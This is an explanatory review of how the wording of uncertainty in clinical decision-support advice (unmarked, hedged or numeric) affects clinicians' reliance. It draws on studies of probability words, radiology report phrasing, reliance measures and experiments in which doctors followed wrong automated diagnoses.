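# How the wording of uncertainty in recommendations affects clinicians' reliance on decision support

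## What is being compared, and how is reliance measured?

Decision support tools are software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. They range from rule-based alerts, which appear when a prescription or test result meets a fixed condition, to programs that classify medical images and language models that write advice in prose. All of them are wrong some of the time, and they differ in how much uncertainty they show the clinician. Researchers who study the wording of uncertainty ask whether that difference changes what clinicians do with the advice, especially when it is wrong.

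When a patient comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and chest pain, a decision support tool could present the same calculation in three ways. An unmarked recommendation, such as "Start anticoagulation" (blood-thinning drugs), has no word, number or graphic to show the level of certainty. Verbal hedges are words or phrases that signal doubt, as in "Consider anticoagulation; a clot is likely". Stated confidence gives the probability as a number or graph, such as "82% probability of a clot".

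The messages also differ in whether they recommend an action. "Start anticoagulation" is prescriptive advice, which tells the clinician what to do. "82% probability of a clot" is descriptive advice, which reports a finding or a risk and leaves the action open. "Consider" falls between the two and is ambiguous, because the doubt might concern the clot, or the clot might be nearly certain and the treatment a close call because the patient had a bleed last month. An experiment that replaces "Start anticoagulation" with "82% probability of a clot" changes both the certainty expressed and the type of advice, and either could explain a difference in behaviour. A cleaner comparison keeps the action the same by testing "Start anticoagulation" against "Start anticoagulation (82% probability of a clot)".

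### Doubt about the patient and doubt about the answer

A tool may give two patients the same 82% probability of a clot based on very different amounts of evidence. The first patient resembles thousands in the training data, of whom about 82 in 100 had a clot. The second has a rare combination of illnesses that appears a dozen times in the data, and with more such cases the tool might have estimated 60% or 95%.

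Statisticians call the doubt in the common case aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* defines it as the uncertainty that would remain even with the best possible model and unlimited examples to learn from. A human with the same information could do no better, though additional information, such as another scan, might help. The doubt in the rare case is mostly epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the gap between the model and the truth. *CURE-AI*, a framework for designing clinical tools, similarly distinguishes ambiguity that exists in the patient's care whether or not the tool is used from uncertainty that arises inside the software.

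When the patient's outcome is uncertain, the clinician has to accept a risk and manage it, but when the tool's estimate is uncertain, she has reason to gather more data, ask a colleague or disregard the output. Most clinical AI systems merge both kinds of uncertainty into a single confidence score, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. Most clinical prediction models give one figure for a patient's risk with no interval around it, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. A clinician who sees only "82%" or "likely" cannot tell which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

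Even a bare percentage needs a label to show what it measures. If a tool estimates an 18% chance of a clot and therefore reports "no clot", its confidence in that report is 82%. Both numbers are correct, and a hurried reader could mistake one for the other.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated tool marks cases 80%, about 80% of them turn out right. Calibration is measured over many cases, so one patient's outcome can't show that an 82% was wrong. A tool can also be well calibrated without being useful. If one in five patients with a suspected clot has one, a tool that prints "20%" for all of them is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the clinician tell which patients have a clot. An unmarked recommendation states no confidence to check, and a word such as "likely" can be checked only after someone decides which numbers it stands for.

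### Reliance as behaviour

Reliance is what a clinician does with the advice, whether she follows it, moves towards it or sets it aside. Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match reliance. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who distrusts her bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it still looks like the best decision available. Conversely, a hedge could conceivably make a tool seem more honest while making clinicians follow it less. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of decisions when measuring reliance.

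Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Automation bias is narrower than overreliance and means the tendency to follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine. Overreliance and underreliance can occur in the same group of people. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a randomised experiment with videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Participants disregarded correct guidance in 16% of cases and changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to incorrect ones.

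Researchers do not agree on how to score a mistake that the clinician would have made anyway. Suppose a doctor reads a scan as clear, the tool wrongly agrees, and the patient goes home with a clot. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe a "traditional view" under which this is overreliance, because the final decision matches wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because the record does not show whether the tool influenced the decision. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional scoring and ten used the scoring of Schemmer and colleagues, so two papers that report "overreliance" may have counted different things. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, which limits how well their results apply to clinicians.

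### The measures

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. It counts a clinician as agreeing even if she would have reached the same answer alone, so a high rate may show only that she and the tool are both competent.

The switch rate deals with that problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of decisions that people change to match the advice, divided by the number of cases in which their first answer and the advice disagreed. It still doesn't measure whether those changes improved the decisions, since a clinician who abandons a right diagnosis for a wrong one raises the rate as much as one who corrects a mistake.

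A switch rate also requires a first answer, which sequential designs collect by having the clinician answer before seeing the advice and again afterwards. In a concurrent design, the clinician sees the advice from the start. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer concurrent designs because many real decisions involve no independent human judgement beforehand and because people may anchor on their first answer. Such anchoring could plausibly reduce the effect of wording. However, a concurrent design doesn't show what the clinician would have decided alone, so researchers have to compare a group given unmarked advice with a group given hedged advice and count how often each follows wrong recommendations.

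When the answer is a quantity, such as a dose or a probability, researchers often use weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor puts the chance of a clot at 40%, sees advice of 80% and settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) used this measure with 283 palliative care clinicians, nearly all working in Britain, who estimated whether patients would survive the next two weeks. Everyone received the same advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half from another clinician. The average weight was 0.44 for advice attributed to the algorithm and 0.31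 for advice attributed to the clinician.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and Bruun and colleagues dropped those cases. It exceeds 1 when someone overshoots the advice, and they capped those values at 1. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.5 could come from clinicians who all move halfway towards the advice or from a group in which half ignore it and half adopt it completely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats this caution from earlier work.

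There is some reason to expect wording to affect weight of advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from research on advice in general. It found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. However, describing an adviser is different from hedging one piece of advice, and weight of advice does not measure whether the advice deserved to be followed.

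Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures of reliance for cases in which the advice contradicts a person's first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep their answer despite wrong advice. They tested these measures outside medicine, in an experiment where 200 online participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. With plain advice, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. When the tool also highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, a statistically borderline increase, and relative self-reliance hardly changed. The case for hedging rests on the hope that it will instead help people resist wrong advice without making them reject correct advice.

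### A worked example

Suppose a clinician judges whether each of 100 patients with a suspected clot has one, then sees unmarked advice on each. Her first answer is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30. Right advice contradicts 20 of her 30 wrong answers, and she adopts it in 14 of those 20 cases, so her relative AI reliance is 70%. Wrong advice contradicts 10 of her 70 right answers, and she keeps her answer in 6 of those 10, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. In the remaining 70 cases, she and the tool agree and she keeps her answer. She gains 14 right answers and loses 4, so she finishes with 70 + 14 − 4 = 80 right decisions.

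Now the manufacturer hedges every recommendation, and the clinician becomes warier of all of them. She adopts 10 of the 20 helpful corrections and resists 8 of the 10 misleading ones.

| Measure | Unmarked advice | Hedged advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 88 of 100 (88%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Switch rate | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
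| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 78% |

With the hedge, she relied on the advice less but was also less accurate overall. She gave up a right answer 2 times instead of 4, but she made 4 fewer corrections. Counting only the cases where the advice was wrong would make the hedge look like a success. If the hedge had appeared only where the advice was likely to be wrong, she might have kept all 14 corrections, resisted 8 of the 10 misleading recommendations and finished with 82% accuracy.

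Whether hedging every recommendation improves final accuracy depends on the tool. Final accuracy is the clinician's initial accuracy, plus the corrections she accepts, minus the right answers she gives up. If the mix were reversed, so that right advice contradicted 10 of her errors and wrong advice contradicted 20 of her right answers, and her habits stayed the same, unmarked advice would take her from 70% to 69%, and hedged advice would take her to 71%. This calculation also counts a missed clot and an unnecessary course of anticoagulants as equally bad, which few clinicians would accept.

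*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to the usual definition of overreliance. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the tool when the two disagree, and calls it overreliance only if that probability is higher than an ideal decision-maker would choose with the same information. Suppose the case notes always contain enough to tell good advice from bad. The ideal clinician would then follow 20 of the 30 contradicting recommendations and get 90 cases right. The real clinician followed 18 when the advice was unmarked, so by this definition she relied on the tool slightly too little, even though 4 of those 18 recommendations were wrong.

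Most of her shortfall came from failing to tell good advice from bad, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. With 18 well-chosen switches she would have scored 88, so discrimination loss accounts for 8 of the 10 cases separating her from the ideal, and how much she relied on the advice accounts for the other 2. With hedged advice she made only 12 switches and fell 12 cases short, 8 from relying too little and 4 from poor discrimination. Real case notes are never as informative as this ideal assumes, and a more realistic ideal would make both gaps smaller. The decomposition is still useful because it separates hedging that makes clinicians more selective from hedging that only makes them reluctant.

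### How much of the evidence comes from clinicians

Few experiments with clinicians allow this kind of accounting. For their review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) searched three databases up to 1 May 2025. They looked for studies in which health professionals used AI decision support on a task that matched their clinical knowledge, and in which the researchers measured or varied something that might change the result. They kept 45 of 5,850 articles. Two of those tested the effect of conveying how certain the tool was. Two tested communication style; one compared prescriptive with descriptive advice, and the other tried an assertive manner. Two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and the rest were surveys and laboratory simulations.

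Much of the pool used images or video (29 studies), and 36 studies concerned diagnosis. Only three used language models, which give advice in full sentences that can include words such as "may" and "probably". Twelve used simulated AI, with advice scripted by the researchers. This is less of a drawback for studying wording, because the researchers can decide exactly which recommendations are wrong and how each one is phrased.

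The choice of measures is a bigger obstacle. Only 18 of the 45 studies recorded what clinicians did with the advice. Eight of these used agreement, five counted switches on a two-way decision and two used weight of advice. Only two specifically measured agreement with wrong advice. Thirty-three studies measured performance, mostly as accuracy, but Schoeffer and colleagues show that accuracy can rise simply because people follow more of a good tool's advice, even if they get no better at catching its errors.

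Jackson and colleagues' exclusions also affect the counts. They excluded tools that run only on explicitly programmed rules, so research on conventional alerts is missing. They also required at least 30 decision-makers, which removed 222 studies at the full-text stage, more than any other criterion. They explain that very small samples are unlikely to yield general results about differences between people, such as whether explanations raise a clinician's trust, and that the cutoff kept the number of articles manageable.

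The statistical reason for the cutoff is sound for questions about people but weaker for questions about wording, because researchers can vary the wording each person sees. If ten radiologists each read 200 scans, half with hedged advice and half without, they make 2,000 decisions, and Jackson and colleagues grant that a study below their cutoff can be well powered at the level of individual decisions. Ten radiologists are still too few to show how the next hundred would behave. The counts of two studies on certainty and two on style therefore cover only the larger experiments with AI tools, and the 222 may include smaller ones on wording.

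## What do clinicians understand by words such as "probably" and "may"?

Before a verbal hedge can affect a clinician's decision, she has to interpret how much certainty it expresses. If the developer used "likely" to mean 82% and she reads it as 60%, she has misunderstood the advice before weighing it against anything else. Researchers have studied how clinicians interpret such words since at least 1980, mostly by giving doctors a list of them and asking what percentage each one means. These surveys measure what a clinician understands by a word, but not how she would act on advice that contained it.

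### Percentages for common words

Two of the classic studies appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Expressions of Probability* (Bryant and Norman, 1980) was a single page. *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (Kong, Barnett and colleagues, 1986) surveyed physicians, medical students and other medical professionals over a nationwide computer network. Respondents gave a percentage for each of 12 expressions describing the chance that a patient with an unspecified disease would have a given symptom. The medians of the three groups were almost the same.

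In *Words or numbers*, O'Brien (1989) gave general practitioners 23 phrases and asked them to imagine telling a patient how likely a new prescription was to cause a headache. He analysed 52 replies and compared some of his results with the two earlier studies.

| Word | Bryant and Norman (mean) | Kong and colleagues (median) | O'Brien (median) | Middle half of O'Brien's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
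| Certain | 95% | 99% | 95% | 90–100% |
| Probable | 77% | 70% | 75% | 60–80% |
| Likely | 73% | 70% | 70% | 60–80% |
| Possible | 47% | 20% | 25% | 20–40% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 11% | 13% | 10–20% |

The averages are close, except for "possible". Bryant and Norman reported means where the others reported medians, but that explains little of the gap for "possible", because O'Brien's mean was only 30%. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) tabulated averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Most averages varied only modestly from study to study, but "possible" was again an exception.

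Individual doctors' answers vary much more than the averages do. A quarter of O'Brien's GPs put "likely" at 60% or below, and another quarter put it at 80% or above. For "significant chance", the middle half of answers ran from 23% to 70%. "Could be", the phrase on his list closest to "may be", had a median of 30%, with the middle half of answers running from 23% to 50%. The GPs seemed to know which phrases people interpret differently, as their ratings of each phrase's ambiguity closely matched the actual spread of answers (a rank correlation of 0.86).

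Ott (2021), in *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted*, surveyed 131 American-trained physicians about 27 words and found a similar spread. "Possible" had a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 23 points. Ott concludes that doctors misunderstand such words more than 90% of the time. This overstates the problem because he counts every answer that differs from the most common one as a disagreement, even when one doctor wrote 70% for "probably" and colleagues wrote 75%. The standard deviations are better evidence of disagreement, and they are still large.

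Opposite terms do not imply probabilities that add up to 100% either. O'Brien's medians for "likely" and "unlikely" total 83%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, also found that positive expressions usually have values closer to 50% than their negatives do. On O'Brien's figures, "a clot is unlikely" suggests a 13% chance of a clot, while "the scan is likely to be clear" suggests 30%, though a developer could easily treat the two sentences as interchangeable.

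Clinicians also interpret the same word differently depending on the event it describes. O'Brien describes an experiment by Mapes in which GPs interpreted the word "rare" for the side effects of two kinds of drug. For beta-blockers, 59.4% took it to mean less than 1 in 1,000, compared with 20.7% for antihistamines. O'Brien suggests that the doctors' knowledge of each drug shaped their reading of the word. If clinicians read a tool's hedges in the same way, their prior opinion affects both their own estimate and how they interpret the advice that was supposed to correct it.

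### One word read two ways

Suppose a tool estimates an 82% chance of a clot and prints "A clot is likely". Two doctors look at the same record, and each puts the chance at 40% before reading the advice. Dr A takes "likely" to mean 60% and Dr B takes it to mean 80%, the lower and upper quartiles among O'Brien's GPs. Both give the tool equal weight, moving halfway from 40% towards their reading of the advice, so Dr A finishes at 50% and Dr B at 60%. If both use a threshold of 55% for starting anticoagulation before the scan, Dr B starts it and Dr A waits. If the tool had printed "82%" and both had still moved halfway, both would have finished at 61% and started treatment.

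The same word could also mislead a researcher who measures weight of advice. She knows that the tool's estimate was 82%, so she calculates:

Dr A: (50 − 40) / (82 − 40) = 0.24

Dr B: (60 − 40) / (82 − 40) = 0.48

Dr B appears to rely on the tool twice as much as Dr A, although each doctor gave a weight of 0.5 to the advice as she understood it. If an experiment on hedging doesn't ask participants what they took the hedge to mean, researchers can mistake a difference in interpretation for a difference in reliance.

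A clinician who uses one tool for long enough might learn what "likely" means in its recommendations. That depends on how consistently she interprets the word, and the evidence on how consistently people do this is mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews suggesting that each person interprets such words consistently but that people differ from one another. For example, one person may always read "likely" as at least 50% and another as at least 75%. It also cites studies that dispute this consistency, because the same person's reading can shift with the context.

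### Certainty phrases in radiology reports

Radiologists' reports, which convey uncertainty in writing to other doctors, are a close human parallel to descriptive advice from a tool. In *Communication in radiology*, da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022) asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians at a cancer centre in São Paulo to place ten common phrases on a scale from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Agreement was poor, with kappa values between 0.10 and 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

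The group averages were again close for most terms. "Suggestive", for example, averaged 7.8 among radiologists and 7.6 among referring physicians. The gaps were widest for "possible" (6.9 among radiologists and 7.8 among referring physicians) and "suspicious" (8.2 and 7.4). Referring physicians rated "possible" almost as high as "probably" (8.0), so they may miss the extra doubt a radiologist means to convey by choosing "possible". Radiologists' scores for "compatible" averaged 9.2 and ranged from 1 to 10, but a few people may have used the scale backwards, as four of O'Brien's respondents seem to have done.

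Surveys of this kind can't show whether the phrases match what patients turn out to have. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 983 CT reports from a hospital in Bangkok with the patients' final diagnoses. One radiologist sorted the reports by the language of their conclusions. As a group, the radiologists who wrote the reports chose words that reflected the patients' risk. Appendicitis was the final diagnosis for 0.8% of patients with negative reports, 35.5% of those with indeterminate reports and 95.2% of those with positive reports.

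When sorting reports, the researchers counted "likely" as positive and "probable" as indeterminate. Yet Reagan and colleagues found that expressions built on the two words are numerically synonymous, and O'Brien's GPs gave them identical quartiles. A surgeon who shared the researchers' convention would treat a "likely" report very differently from a "probable" one, even though their writers may have meant the same thing.

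Two other radiologists reread the 152 indeterminate reports, without the images, and tried to infer how sure each writer had been. They moved 33 of the reports to the negative category and none to the positive. Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. One report stated that appendicitis "cannot be excluded", and both readers took it to describe a normal appendix. The hedging in the 33 reports had made near-negative findings look unresolved. Experienced colleagues could recognize this from the full text, but a clinician reading a tool's one-line message has less text to judge from.

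### Words for the strength of a recommendation

"May" is ambiguous because it can express a probability, as in "the patient may have a clot", or, in prescriptive advice, permission, as in "you may start anticoagulation". Writers of clinical guidelines have long used verbs such as "must", "should" and "consider" to show how strongly they recommend an action, based on the strength of the evidence.

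In earlier surveys, including one of the health services community by Lomotan and colleagues (2010), "must" conveyed the strongest obligation. *Evidence-informed language* (Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) says that guideline writers usually avoid the word because it can imply a legal duty. The paper's survey, one of the largest on how doctors read this kind of language, ran online in Germany, Austria and Switzerland from September 2021 to March 2022. The respondents were 1,081 physicians, most of them specialists, and 539 medical students, all of whom volunteered and answered in German.

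The first part tested words for evidence by asking participants to compare three sentences about an unnamed drug, in which treatment "causes" improved life expectancy, "is associated with" it, or "could improve" it. Editors of heart journals had proposed "associated with" to mark results from non-randomised studies, which are weaker evidence that a treatment works. A German doctors' association had proposed "could" for the same purpose. Only 48.5% of participants ranked "associated with" below "causes", as the editors intended, while 87.3% ranked "could" below it. The most common misreading, made by 42.9% of students and 36.8% of physicians, was to treat "associated with" and "causes" as equally strong. Many readers would therefore miss the caution in a tool's message that a drug "is associated with" better survival.

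The second part tested four grades of recommendation from GRADE, a system for rating evidence and recommendations: strong or weak, for or against a treatment. For each grade, participants chose a firm response (treat all eligible patients, or treat none), a selective response or "only consider treatment". They then used a slider to show how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat, or ticked a box if they could not give a number.

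| Recommendation | Firm response, physicians | Firm response, students | Patients treated out of 100, mean (standard deviation) | Could not give a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for | 85.8% | 90.5% | 88.0 (13.9) | 15.9% |
| Weak, for | 8.8% | 8.3% | 46.4 (24.7) | 25.6% |
| Weak, against | 44.0% | 33.2% | 19.0 (22.3) | 26.3% |
| Strong, against | 90.5% | 84.8% | 7.3 (21.3) | 16.4% |

Changing "strong" to "weak" in a positive recommendation nearly halved the number of patients whom participants intended to treat and made their answers much less predictable. For the weak positive recommendation, most physicians' answers fell anywhere between 30 and 80 patients in 100. The extra phrases did little to narrow this range, because participants who chose "selected patients" and those who chose "only consider" gave heavily overlapping numbers.

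Physicians were slightly but fairly consistently less inclined to treat than students. Given a weak positive recommendation, 46.8% of physicians would "only consider" treating, compared with 38.8% of students, and physicians intended to treat 45 patients in 100, compared with 50 for students. Physicians were also more willing to treat nobody when the recommendation was negative, and less likely to say that they couldn't give a number. These differences are much smaller than the variation within each group, so clinical experience did not lead doctors to interpret "weak" in the same way.

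Some of the variation may come from the design. Griebenow and colleagues supplied no clinical case, so one respondent might have pictured a statin and another a risky operation. A weak recommendation is also supposed to leave room for judgement, so 46 patients in 100 is not a wrong answer. Some respondents also misread the slider. Eighty-five said that they would treat nobody and then marked 100, apparently counting the patients they would leave untreated. The researchers excluded them, but less obvious mistakes of the same kind could have widened the spread for negative recommendations. Even so, softening "start" to "consider" in a tool is likely to make clinicians' intentions more varied as well as more cautious. Experiments with right and wrong advice are needed to show whether their actual decisions improve.

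### The hedges that clinicians write themselves

Some language models now draft clinical notes from the audio of consultations, and clinicians correct the drafts before signing them. The corrections show where clinicians find the wording too certain or not certain enough, although the drafts are not recommendations. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 62,811 sections of outpatient notes at University of California Health, where clinicians used products from two vendors. A program searched the rewritten passages for 536 terms.

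In 4,803 sections, clinicians rewrote passages that had no hedges and added some. In 3,135 others, they removed every hedge from the passages they rewrote. Edits changed hedging terms that signal more or less certainty in 6,568 sections, of which 3,440 became less certain overall, 2,516 became more certain, and the rest had no net change. The most frequent swap was from "likely" to "possibly" (71 times), and "likely" was changed to "possible" another 20 times. For O'Brien's GPs, a change from "likely" to "possible" would lower the probability from 70% to 25%. The reverse swap, from "possibly" to "likely", was not among the ten most common, so it happened at most 19 times.

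Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to move drafts towards greater uncertainty, but the totals support this less strongly than they first appear to. Clinicians mostly made passages longer when they rewrote them. In sections with any hedge, the average rewritten text grew by 55%, from 12.75 to 19.80 words, and the number of hedges grew by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, so the number of hedges per word hardly changed. The list of terms also contained 386 that express doubt and only 46 that express certainty, so almost any added text would push the score towards doubt. The list included "or" and "if", which appear in eight of the ten most common swaps. The few changes from "likely" to "possibly" are the clearest evidence of deliberate softening.

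The pattern also varied by specialty. Dermatologists' edits moved furthest towards doubt, while those of urologists and endocrinologists moved on average towards certainty. This may be partly because clinicians also hedge for reasons other than reporting a probability. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection. A reader who knows this has to guess how much of a hedge reflects doubt and how much is self-protection, and may read a tool's hedges the same way.

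### Standard vocabularies

One remedy is to fix the meaning of each word in advance. The United Nations climate panel does this with a published scale on which "likely" means a probability above 66%. Mosteller and Youtz thought that the average probabilities people assigned to most expressions were stable enough to build such a scale. They also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%. In medicine, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center introduced a short list of certainty terms for its radiologists over five years, and da Silva and colleagues report that it won broad approval. In their survey, 86% of referring physicians and 68% of radiologists fully supported a standard list.

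Such a code is easy to apply in software. A developer can program a tool to print "likely" only when its estimate falls within a set range, whereas the 39 radiologists behind the Bangkok reports would each have to learn and remember the code. But clinicians still have to read the word as the code defines it, and the evidence on whether readers do this is discouraging, though most of it comes from outside medicine. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this evidence. The numbers readers assigned to the words matched the climate panel's definitions poorly, and giving readers the conversion table improved the match only slightly. Their numbers were too low for words that express high probabilities and too high for words that express low ones. If clinicians did the same, they would read a tool's "very likely" as less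 certain than the developer intended, and its "very unlikely" as less reassuring.

The words used for risk in drug labelling cause a similar problem for the public. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review of 33 studies of lay readers, found that average estimates for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%. In the nine studies that allowed a comparison, people's estimates were far above the European Commission's official meanings for such terms. Mapes's GPs also disagreed about "rare", although doctors know more about side effects than patients do.

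Readers have to look up a code that sits in a separate table, and Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that people often ignore such guidelines. They tested four ways of presenting the definitions with 924 online participants. One put the range directly after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", a practice Ott recommends for medical articles. A tool could easily do the same, but the clinician would then be reading a number as well as a word. The range would also omit the tool's exact estimate, since the climate panel's definition of "likely" covers both 67% and 82%.

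## Do clinicians follow wrong advice that carries no sign of doubt?

Advice that carries no sign of doubt has no hedge for clinicians to misread, but it also gives them no warning when the tool is wrong. In several experiments, a substantial share of clinicians followed wrong advice of this kind. Few of these experiments can show whether they followed it because it lacked a hedge.

### Wrong readings of ECGs and X-rays

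Machines that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, usually print an automated diagnosis with it. *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) and *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues) appear to analyse the same 9,000 ECG readings. Thirty junior doctors at a hospital in Brno, half training in cardiology and half in other specialties, read the same 100 tracings three times, with four-week gaps. One round had no automated diagnosis, one had a single diagnosis for each tracing, and the last had four to choose from. In the single-diagnosis round, the researchers deliberately made half of the diagnoses wrong.

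The doctors accepted nearly 90% of the right diagnoses. Cardiology trainees also accepted 30.7% of the wrong ones and the other doctors 42.3%, though this difference could be due to chance. According to Bond and colleagues, a wrong diagnosis cut accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. The same doctors also read every tracing without help, so the experiment can show that wrong advice left them less accurate than no advice.

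Acceptance rates were higher in a study of chest X-rays. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients. Each case came with findings and a proposed diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Some participants believed the advice came from an AI system, and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that the adviser performed "on par with experts in the field".

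The supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their diagnoses no less, so their ratings were a poor measure of their reliance. Among radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both, compared with 41.7% and 17.3% of the other physicians. The rest accepted one of the two, so radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%.

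Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a type of person. If every radiologist had decided by coin toss whether to accept each wrong diagnosis, 25% would have accepted both and 25% would have rejected both, which is close to what happened. The experiment also had no round without advice, so some physicians might have missed the diagnosis even without the wrong advice. The researchers tried to make the wrong diagnoses plausible and supplied X-ray findings to support them, which may be why physicians accepted them more often than the doctors in Brno accepted wrong ECG diagnoses.

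Physicians in both experiments seem to have had some doubts. Gaube's participants were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. In Brno, even when the cardiology trainees read a tracing correctly, they were less confident if the automated diagnosis was wrong (7.8 out of 10) than if it was right (8.4). Gaube and colleagues suggest that a tool that communicated its own confidence could prevent overreliance when the physician already has doubts. The idea is reasonable, but their experiment didn't test it.

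A simulated mammography tool had an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The tool's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to below 50% at every level of experience.

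There is less evidence from real practice, where researchers have to find errors afterwards. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. A much larger study, *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, found that physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 automated reports. That figure doesn't separate right reports from wrong ones, so the 70% left unchanged isn't evidence of overreliance.

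### When the patients' outcomes contradict the tool

Most of these clinicians could not find out during the experiment that the advice was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a chance to discover this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 participants. They recruited the physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and relied on self-reported profession.

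Each physician imagined treating 60 patients for an invented disease, using a drug still under development. An AI system had supposedly labeled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment it helped everyone equally, and in the second it helped nobody. At the end, physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group, from 0 to 100.

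| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

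Physicians gave the drug according to the labels and, after seeing 60 outcomes, still believed that it worked better in the "highly sensitive" group. In the second experiment, they also judged a useless drug to be moderately effective. Physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, where 3 meant neutral and 4 "somewhat reliable". Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted how they gave the drug.

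In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the labels look accurate. At their average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because physicians had withheld an effective drug from nearly half of those others. A physician who noticed which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the error, she had to compare the two groups using only the patients she had treated.

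This can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physician did. On average, physicians withheld the drug from about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. One possible explanation is that, when asked about effectiveness, physicians reported the recovery rate among treated patients instead of the difference the drug made. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which matches that recovery rate. They also left only three to seven of these patients untreated, so they had few to compare with.

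Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective in that group. They may have learned from treating these patients, or they may have treated more of them because they doubted the label from the start. Vinas and colleagues point out that the study's design can't show which explanation is correct.

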